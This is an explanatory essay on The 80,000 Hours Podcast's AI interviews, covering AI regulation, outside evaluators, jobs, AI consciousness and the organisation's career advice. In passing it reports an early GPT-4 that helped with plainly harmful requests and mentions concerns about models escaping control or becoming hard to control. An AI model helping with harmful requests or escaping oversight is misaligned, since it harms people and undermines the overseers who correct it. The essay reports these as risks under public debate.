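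Some people, including Sam Altman, had proposed a version of the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Klein struggled to see how it would work. He said that uranium is hard to get and that everyone knew what nuclear weapons could do after Hiroshima, whereas most people thought of AI as a consumer product. He asked whether the US would bomb Brazil if Brazil wanted a powerful AI of its own. Wiblin described a "Manhattan Project for AI safety", in which governments would spend billions on research. Klein was "very much for" the spending. He objected only to the name, because he didn't think the public believed it needed a Manhattan Project.

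Klein expected Congress to act only after something went wrong, so he wanted people to have detailed proposals ready and to know the staff who would write the bill. He was struck by how many of his friends feared extinction but couldn't say which politicians were working on AI.

Tantum Collins had seen the same problem from inside government. In Wiblin and Harris's *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider* (2023), he said that nobody in the US government was clearly in charge of AI. The White House had several teams working on it, and so did the Department of Energy, which also handles much of the country's nuclear security. Collins was pleased that worries about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons fitted national security officials' existing work. Klein, however, worried that those officials might respond to a dangerous technology by trying to own the most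 of it, as they had with nuclear weapons.

Collins favoured public money for safety research and something like nutrition labels for AI systems, so that ordinary users could tell what a system was good for. But he didn't want experts to settle these questions alone, however competent they were. At DeepMind he had worked on using language models to help large groups of people deliberate. He worried that governments would adopt AI without thinking about how it would change them, and that autocracies would end up stronger than democracies.

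Compute thresholds did become law, though mostly without the licences. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI set its reporting threshold at Anderljung's figure of 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later that year, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

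Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since asked for more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. His plan is close to what Anderljung wanted, and it drew the objection Klein had predicted. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture". Anthropic has also tried Anderljung's banking idea voluntarily. It reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR now have much the same access as employees. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners, although a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose to remove its examiners. Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

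The show has also featured Dean Ball, an opponent of early regulation and the lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan. Ball thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (2025). But he thinks nobody knows enough about the technology yet to govern it well, and that bad early rules could be hard to undo. Wiblin summarises his view as being that governments should regulate companies rather than single out models by how much compute went into them. DeepSeek's cheap model is a good argument for his view that governments shouldn't rely on a fixed compute threshold. His case against risk assessments is weaker, because they are one way a government could learn more about the technology.

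### Suleyman and OpenAI

Mustafa Suleyman was asking for tighter control of AI while building some of the largest models in the world. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he argued that AI and biotechnology would soon let small groups do enormous harm, and that frightened governments might respond with mass surveillance. He proposed "containment", meaning keeping powerful technologies under control as they spread. His ten-part programme included a huge safety research effort, audits of what models can do, international treaties, and using control over the chip supply to gain time.

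Suleyman's company, Inflection AI, was assembling one of the world's largest AI supercomputers. He told Wiblin that within 18 months it would be training models 100 times larger than the current frontier models. When Wiblin asked whether that was dangerous, Suleyman said he didn't think a training run of that size was dangerous in itself, because he didn't expect a model to escape or start improving itself just because it was bigger. He thought AI that pursued its own goals might become a serious concern in about ten years, and he wanted people to prepare for it.

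This position is consistent, but it requires Suleyman to know roughly what a model 100 times larger will be able to do. Anderljung began his case for regulation with the fact that developers don't know this. Suleyman's position also leaves out competitors, who would have one more reason to hurry. Inflection left the race in March 2024, when Suleyman went to run Microsoft's consumer AI business and took much of the staff with him.

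Nathan Labenz tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. The first version he tested, in 2022, would help with almost anything, including plainly harmful requests, and a later version that was supposed to be safer wasn't much better. Labenz thought OpenAI was putting too little effort into the testing. He contacted a member of its board, who hadn't tried the model, and OpenAI then dropped him from the project. Labenz told this story after the board fired Altman in November 2023. He offered it as possible background to the board's distrust of Altman, but didn't claim to know why the board had acted.

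Labenz still gave OpenAI a good deal of credit. The GPT-4 it eventually released was much better behaved, it had promised serious resources to Leike's team, and it supported rules for the most powerful models that would leave small developers alone. His main complaint was that he didn't see why OpenAI was so determined to build AGI when the world had barely begun to use the systems it already had.

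Outside testers are in a stronger position now than Labenz was when he had to find a board member and hope that she would listen. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that can publish their own findings, although it can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

### Jobs and the telephone exchange

Michael Webb, an economist who had worked at DeepMind and for the British government, thought AI would probably change work more slowly than people feared. His best example was the telephone exchange. At first, human operators connected calls by plugging cables into a switchboard. An automatic exchange existed by 1892, but Webb said the number of human operators peaked in 1920, when AT&T, which employed them, was the largest employer in the country. The number in the US actually peaked around the middle of the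 century, at roughly 350,000, which strengthens his point. A few operators were still connecting calls by hand around 1980.

Once an invention can do a job, companies still have to rebuild other equipment and procedures around it, and customers, regulators and unions may slow them down. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because the big gains came only when owners redesigned the buildings. In the meantime, demand can grow faster than machines replace people, as it did for telephone calls.

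AI might not follow this pattern. Companies can get it over the internet, on computers they already own, and workers can use it by typing ordinary sentences. It also keeps improving while companies are adopting it and, unlike switchboards, might help them reorganise. Webb took these differences seriously, but still expected the old obstacles to matter. He was also sceptical that AI would cause explosive economic growth, and Wiblin and Rodriguez later placed his doubts directly after Davidson's argument that it would.

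Rodriguez and Webb spoke when there was little evidence from AI itself. There is more now, and it is worrying. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from companies not hiring rather than from layoffs.

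The report names AI as a possible cause. AI is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the fall began only a month after GPT-4 came out, before many companies could have reorganised around it. But telephone operator jobs kept growing for decades after the invention that would replace them, and office jobs may have had no such period of growth. Someone waiting for mass layoffs could also easily miss a fall in hiring.

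### Minds that might matter

If AI systems could suffer, people might be harming them. Robert Long thought large language models probably weren't conscious, meaning there was nothing it felt like to be one. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had recently told users that it had feelings, but Long didn't consider this much evidence, because developers train these models to imitate human writing, and people often write about their feelings.

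Long looked instead at scientific theories of consciousness. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised parts at once. Language models didn't clearly work like this. They also had no bodies to protect, and pain in animals seems to exist largely to protect the body. But engineers might build systems with more of these features, perhaps just because they were useful, and Long saw no good reason to rule out consciousness in a computer. Wiblin and Rodriguez have since put his arguments in a compilation with those of Anil Seth, who takes the opposite view that consciousness is probably biological.

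Jeff Sebo considered what people should do while they don't know whether AI systems have minds. They can make the mistake of anthropomorphism, seeing human qualities that aren't there, or of "anthropodenial", refusing to see qualities that are. Sebo thought either tendency could be stronger, depending on the system. People are more likely to make the first mistake with a friendly chatbot and the second with a program that sorts data in a warehouse. But people also profit from using animals and machines, which gives them a reason to prefer denial.

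He and Long had argued in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (2023) that people should give a system some moral weight if there is at least a one in 1,000 chance that it is conscious. They thought some AI systems would meet that threshold by 2030, even on assumptions unfavourable to AI consciousness. The weight given to one system could be small, but among a million copies of a system with a one in 1,000 chance, the expected number of conscious beings is 1,000. The copies are all alike, though, so probably either all of them are conscious or none are, and a policy based on the average will turn out to have been far too careless or far too cautious.

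The AI company Anthropic now acts on a possibility of this kind. In October 2026, it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. *Business Standard* reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026) that the ban covers only extreme cases, and that Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status. Suleyman, who now heads AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and don't suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (December 2026), he has called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

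Sebo has to take that risk into account, since a small chance of preventing suffering might not justify a larger chance of losing control. But Suleyman's objection is about what companies teach their models. A company can forbid users from tormenting a chatbot for fun without telling the chatbot anything about its welfare, and such a rule has almost no downside.

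## How the interviews matched 80,000 Hours' career advice

Listeners who were worried about AI after these interviews could turn to the rest of 80,000 Hours for advice on what to do about it, which the staff had been giving for years. Qureshi (2026) wrote in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that the organisation had argued since 2016 that AI could be catastrophic, and that its concern was not a reaction to ChatGPT.

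### What the staff thought before ChatGPT

The dates support the claim that 80,000 Hours was early. The article on AI catastrophe that the podcast team read aloud in August 2022 came out three months before ChatGPT. It is a problem profile, 80,000 Hours' term for an article assessing how pressing a world problem is and how to work on it. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote it, described it as the organisation's longest and most in-depth problem profile.

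Hilton put the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe within 100 years at around 10%, where a catastrophe meant human extinction or an equally severe and permanent loss of power. He based the figure on other people's estimates, and noted that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%. Wiblin's "greater than 10%" in May 2023 covered much the same outcomes over a shorter period, so he was more worried than Hilton, though perhaps not by much.

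The rest of Hilton's case was about how few people were working on the problem. He estimated about 300 worldwide, with a 90% confidence range of 100 to 1,500. Spending on reducing the worst risks was around $50 million in 2020, compared with billions spent on making AI more capable. One more person can make a bigger difference to a problem that neglected, which matters a great deal to an organisation that gives career advice. A reader asked why the number was still so small after most of a decade. Hilton answered that he had counted strictly, leaving out people who were still training, and that the field had few senior people to teach newcomers. Qureshi's estimate for 2026, which uses a looser definition, is a few thousand.

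Hilton thanked dozens of people for reviews and comments, including Ajeya Cotra, Rohin Shah and Joe Carlsmith, but added that his reviewers wouldn't all agree with him. The podcast released interviews with these three within four weeks of each other in May and June 2023. The interviews fitted the advice well, but this wasn't independent confirmation of it, because some of the same people had contributed to both.

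### New advice in 2023

At first, 80,000 Hours responded to the excitement about AI by pointing people to its existing material. *What our research has found about AI*, its newsletter from late March 2023, remarked that everyone was suddenly talking about the subject. It recommended five podcast episodes, only one of them from that year, and articles on careers in technical safety research, AI governance and information security. It also linked to an interview by Ezra Klein, who came on the show four months later.

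By 9 November, according to 80000_Hours and Bowerman, the staff had released four new career reviews on AI topics, each assessing one line of work, and sent ten newsletters about AI to more than 350,000 subscribers. They had also added information security and expertise in AI hardware to their priority paths, the careers they recommend most.

Other staff worked directly with employers through a headhunting service, which 80,000 Hours had paused in 2021 and later restarted. It did so partly because the staff now thought transformative AI was more likely to come soon and wanted programmes that produced results quickly. By 9 November they had run 48 candidate searches for AI roles at 20 organisations. 80,000 Hours later counted 98 searches for the whole of 2023, so about half or more were for AI roles.

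AI was less dominant on the job board. Users clicked through to AI safety and policy jobs around 190,000 times by 9 November, and to all jobs about 781,000 times over the full year. Allowing for the missing seven weeks, AI jobs probably got between 25% and 30% of the year's clicks. The share of people preparing for AI work may have been higher, since staff thought many of the jobs listed for building general skills would also help with a later career in AI.

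The biggest piece of writing that year was a new edition of the career guide, which was not mainly about AI. The staff rewrote its advice on gaining skills and experience, planning a career and finding work that suits you, and put more emphasis on avoiding harm. 80,000 Hours had previously held up Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a good example of earning money to give away. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the new guide presented him as a cautionary tale. Readers could still use the guide to decide for themselves which problems mattered most. In the month after its launch, newsletter sign-ups were about three times the previous month's.

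### Where the interviews and the advice met

Lennart Heim's interview matches the advice most closely. In a late 2023 article on specialist knowledge, 80,000 Hours described chips as a crucial input to the most advanced AI, and expected people who understood them to become increasingly important to governing it. Heim had made this argument on the show in June, and the staff made AI hardware a priority path some time before 9 November. The interview may have influenced them, but they could also have got the idea from Heim's research, without anyone coordinating the interview and the advice.

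The advice on information security clearly came before Holden Karnofsky's interview. He told Wiblin in July that effective altruists had probably neglected the subject, but the staff had recommended an article on it in March, and the show had interviewed Nova DasSarma about it in June 2022. Karnofsky can't have introduced the staff to the subject, though he may have strengthened the case for making it a priority path.

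Other interviews had little to do with either new priority path. Michael Webb talked about AI and jobs, and Robert Long and Jeff Sebo discussed possible AI minds. The March newsletter also recommended a review of careers in China-related AI policy, but none of the core AI guests of 2023 came on mainly to talk about China. The staff would probably have left fewer gaps if they had planned the interviews to advertise the career reviews.

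Several guests worked at organisations where people had found jobs through the 80,000 Hours job board. Heim and Markus Anderljung were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Shah was at Google DeepMind, and Jan Leike was at OpenAI. A three-hour interview with a possible future colleague is useful to an applicant and good publicity for the employer. When 80,000 Hours staff defended listing jobs at AI companies, they pointed readers to their review of such jobs and to the episode in which Nathan Labenz criticised OpenAI at length.

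### Whether to work at an AI company

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* came out in June 2023, the same month as Shah's interview and two months before Leike's. In it, the staff called these jobs an important option whose effects were hard to assess. They thought many of the jobs could reduce the risk of a catastrophe and that they were among the best ways to gain experience in AI, but that some could do substantial harm. The staff based the review partly on surveys of people they considered experts, and had published answers from one of the surveys by March.

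They became more cautious the following year. Koehler (2024) explained in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that events since the first version had made the staff more concerned. In May 2024, the month Leike left OpenAI, they decided to rewrite it. Koehler mentioned the resignations of safety-focused employees at OpenAI and the company's use of financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising it or acknowledging that the agreements existed.

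The change shows in the lists of advantages and drawbacks. Before the rewrite, the first drawback in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?* was that the jobs were hard to get. In Koehler's version, it was the risk of helping to build AI that could cause extreme harm. "Many roles" with a high potential for good became "some roles". The chance to shape a company's approach to safety was no longer listed as an advantage, and Koehler advised that influencing a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

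Koehler thought it was a reasonable rule of thumb to avoid work whose main effect is to speed up the arrival of transformative AI, at least until someone knows how to build it safely. The rule had exceptions. Safety research, for example, can speed up AI development by making AI more useful, but Koehler guessed that much of it still reduced risk overall.

Koehler was unconvinced by the argument, which applicants sometimes make, that taking a harmful job does no extra harm if somebody else would have taken it anyway. A company usually offers the job to the person it expects to do it best, and doing harmful work well is worse than doing it badly. If good candidates are scarce, accepting also increases the total amount of work the company gets done. The review ended with the verdict "it's complicated", which 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* still gave in 2026.

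In March 2025, Geoffrey Miller wrote on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, that 80,000 Hours had done a lot of harm by encouraging talented young people to join AI companies and improve them from within. He argued that the companies had hired these people, gained a reputation for caring about safety, and kept racing. Koehler replied that the staff were less pessimistic than Miller about AI going well. Koehler also thought a pause would probably help if everyone observed it, but that trying to stop the whole world from developing such a profitable technology was a bad strategy. Miller's complaint is a better argument against the 2023 review than against the rewrite, because by the time of the rewrite Koehler had largely dropped changing the companies' culture as a reason to work for them.

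### Why the surge came in 2023

The staff had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, yet only three of the 24 interviews in 2022 were about it, so their view of AI alone can't explain why coverage increased in 2023. Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, acknowledged that the effort they put into AI had varied over time and between programmes. The one-on-one advisers had been giving priority to people interested in AI while the podcast covered a variety of topics, so the show was catching up with the rest of the organisation.

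There is little sign that management told the podcast to cover more AI. In March 2023, 80,000 Hours published a summary of its review of the previous two years, with plans for the year ahead. These included improving its advice, hiring 12 more people and trying a scripted podcast with a new host, but the summary contains no plan to do more on AI. Management was also unusually busy, because the chief executive had left to run the parent organisation after FTX collapsed.

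News is a better explanation. The March newsletter was openly a response to GPT-4 and the other new systems, and Wiblin announced the run of AI episodes less than two months later. The time it takes to make an episode explains much of the wait between ChatGPT and that announcement. But news doesn't explain why AI interviews became scarcer in the autumn, when President Biden issued his order on AI and OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Slow production doesn't explain it either, since the team would have planned many of the autumn episodes in the summer, when AI still filled the schedule. The likely reason is that they had already released most of the AI interviews they were keenest on, and still thought of the podcast as a show about many problems.

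News about AI most likely set off the surge in interviews. Many podcasts did an episode or two on ChatGPT in 2023, but The 80,000 Hours Podcast did ten AI interviews in 17 weeks because its staff already thought AI might be the most important subject in the world.

### Listening figures and a survey

80,000 Hours estimates listening time across all the podcast's feeds. The table's 2024 share of AI interviews comes from Luisa Rodriguez, who said on the EA Forum that about 12 of that year's 38 episodes had focused on AI.

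| Year | Listening hours | Change from previous year | Share of interviews on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 275,194 | +40% | 13% |
| 2023 | 306,205 | +11% | 42% |
| 2024 | 374,880 | +22% | about 32% |

Growth in listening time slowed in 2023, when AI coverage surged, and recovered in 2024, when AI's share of episodes fell. The figures don't establish that AI put listeners off, because they include time spent on old episodes and 80,000 Hours doesn't break them down by subject. It attributes the growth in 2024 to video, while listening on Spotify and Apple stayed mostly flat. It's also unclear whether listeners had more new interviews in 2023, because the episode numbers rose that year while 80,000 Hours' own count fell. In December 2023, Niel Bowerman called the causes of podcast listening "more mysterious" and admitted having trouble predicting it.

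In 2023, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy surveyed people about what had led them to take an interest in work on global catastrophic risks. *Changes to the 80k podcast* (Hutchinson, 2025) reported that 45% of those whom 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced cited the podcast as an important part of that influence. This was more than for any of the organisation's other programmes, though people could name more than one.

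The 45% is a share of people whom 80,000 Hours had already influenced, so it doesn't mean the podcast changed the careers of nearly half its listeners. It also covers every episode since 2017, including those on pandemics and nuclear war. The figure was probably measured too early to show much effect from the 2023 interviews. 80,000 Hours and Bowerman estimated that people take one to four years to change their plans after the main year in which they use the organisation's services. On that estimate, most career changes caused by the 2023 interviews would have come between 2024 and 2027.

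### The narrowing in 2025

In March 2025, Bowerman announced that 80,000 Hours would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. The staff thought AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030. 80,000 Hours would keep its existing articles on other subjects online but write very few new ones. Rodriguez said the 12 AI episodes of 2024 didn't match the urgency the team felt, and that she now expected about 80% of releases to be about AI.

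Bowerman put the AI share over the previous two years at around 40%. Adding the 14 core AI interviews of 2023 to Rodriguez's 12 for 2024 gives a similar figure, 26 of 71, or 37%. The AI share rose by about 29 percentage points in 2023, and the show never went back to its 2022 balance. The new plan in 2025 would raise the share by an even larger amount, about 40 points.

One objection was to the evidence for AGI by 2030. Bowerman had cited a forecast on Metaculus, a site where people predict future events. David Mathers pointed out that an AI system could meet the forecast's criteria by passing a few tests, one of which involved assembling a model car, even if it couldn't do work that takes days or weeks. Bowerman agreed that the forecast was a mediocre proxy and said the main reason for including it was to show how far expectations had moved. A colleague, Cody Fenwick, said the forecast had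 been for 2056 to 2058 in March 2022 and was now for 2030.

People who had relied on 80,000 Hours for general advice were unhappy for a different reason. Noah Birnbaum, who helped run an effective altruism group at the University of Chicago, had been sending students there for career advice on any cause and expected to stop. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought the change was an improvement because honesty about where the advice led was better than "the mere appearance of openness". Nanda's argument is a good one, and it also applies to the podcast in 2023. The staff already believed AI was the top problem, but someone who discovered the show through an episode on lead poisoning might not have guessed it.

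### Complaints about the later show

Listeners' complaints that the podcast had too much AI date from 2025. In November of that year, Michelle Hutchinson, by then the podcast's director, wrote that about 80% of episodes would be about AI for the foreseeable future, and several regular listeners objected. Matt Lerner listened less and had mostly stopped sharing episodes with people outside effective altruism. He thought many of them would once have listened to three hours on vaccines, subscribed, and learned about AI later. Another listener had recommended the show to dozens of people over the years but to nobody since the change. Ozzie Gooen found that a lot of non-technical discussion of AI, on this show and elsewhere, kept returning to the same questions with little progress.

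Wiblin had started to worry about the same thing. He agreed that the show had "swung too far away" from what listeners had enjoyed until 2025, a criticism that didn't cover 2023, and said he needed more unexpected guests and a wider range of topics. But he also said some repetition might be worthwhile because YouTube was recommending episodes to people who had never heard the arguments. YouTube accounted for 64% of the time people spent on the show in June 2025, up from 20% in 2024. These newcomers may be persuaded by interviews that subscribers find repetitive. Hutchinson told one listener that the show would still run occasional episodes on subjects such as global health, but fewer than before.

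The objectors were a few people on a forum for effective altruists, and they objected while total listening was reaching record levels. The show could still have lost some of its old audience while gaining a larger new one.

The complaint about sceptical guests is harder to limit to 2025. A forum user called JWS wrote in March 2025 that few guests had ever made a full case against the staff's view of AGI, rather than marginal criticisms, and suggested inviting people such as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the AI researcher François Chollet. Yarrow Bouchard made a similar request that November, arguing that even a host who is nearly certain the sceptics are wrong learns to make a better case by talking to them. In 2023 the show interviewed Shah, who was undecided about the danger, and Webb, who doubted that AI would transform the economy quickly, but neither was a substitute for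 a guest who thought the whole approach to AGI was mistaken.

In 2023 itself, readers raised other criticisms. Commenting on the fundraising post that December, they asked why the staff had grown by about 35% while most measures of the organisation's output had hardly moved, and whether its focus on the long-term future was losing it support. Bowerman answered that some of the new hires would take time to produce results and that the measures didn't capture improvements in quality. None of the commenters complained about the AI episodes.

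By 2026 the show had four hosts, and in *Big reveal* Qureshi asked listeners to suggest guests and formats. Judging by their titles, roughly 16 of the 20 releases that 80,000 Hours listed from 31 March to 6 August 2026 were about AI, in line with the 80% Rodriguez had expected. The guests included Shah, who returned to explain where he disagreed with "doomers", and the philosopher Toby Ord, who discussed where forecasts of AGI go wrong, but not Mitchell or Chollet.

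The general advice has changed as well, and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, came on the show in May to explain why. In a note on that episode, collected with 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*, the staff cited some leading researchers who saw a 60% chance that AI would begin automating AI research by the end of 2028, which would leave people much less than 80,000 hours to influence how it goes.
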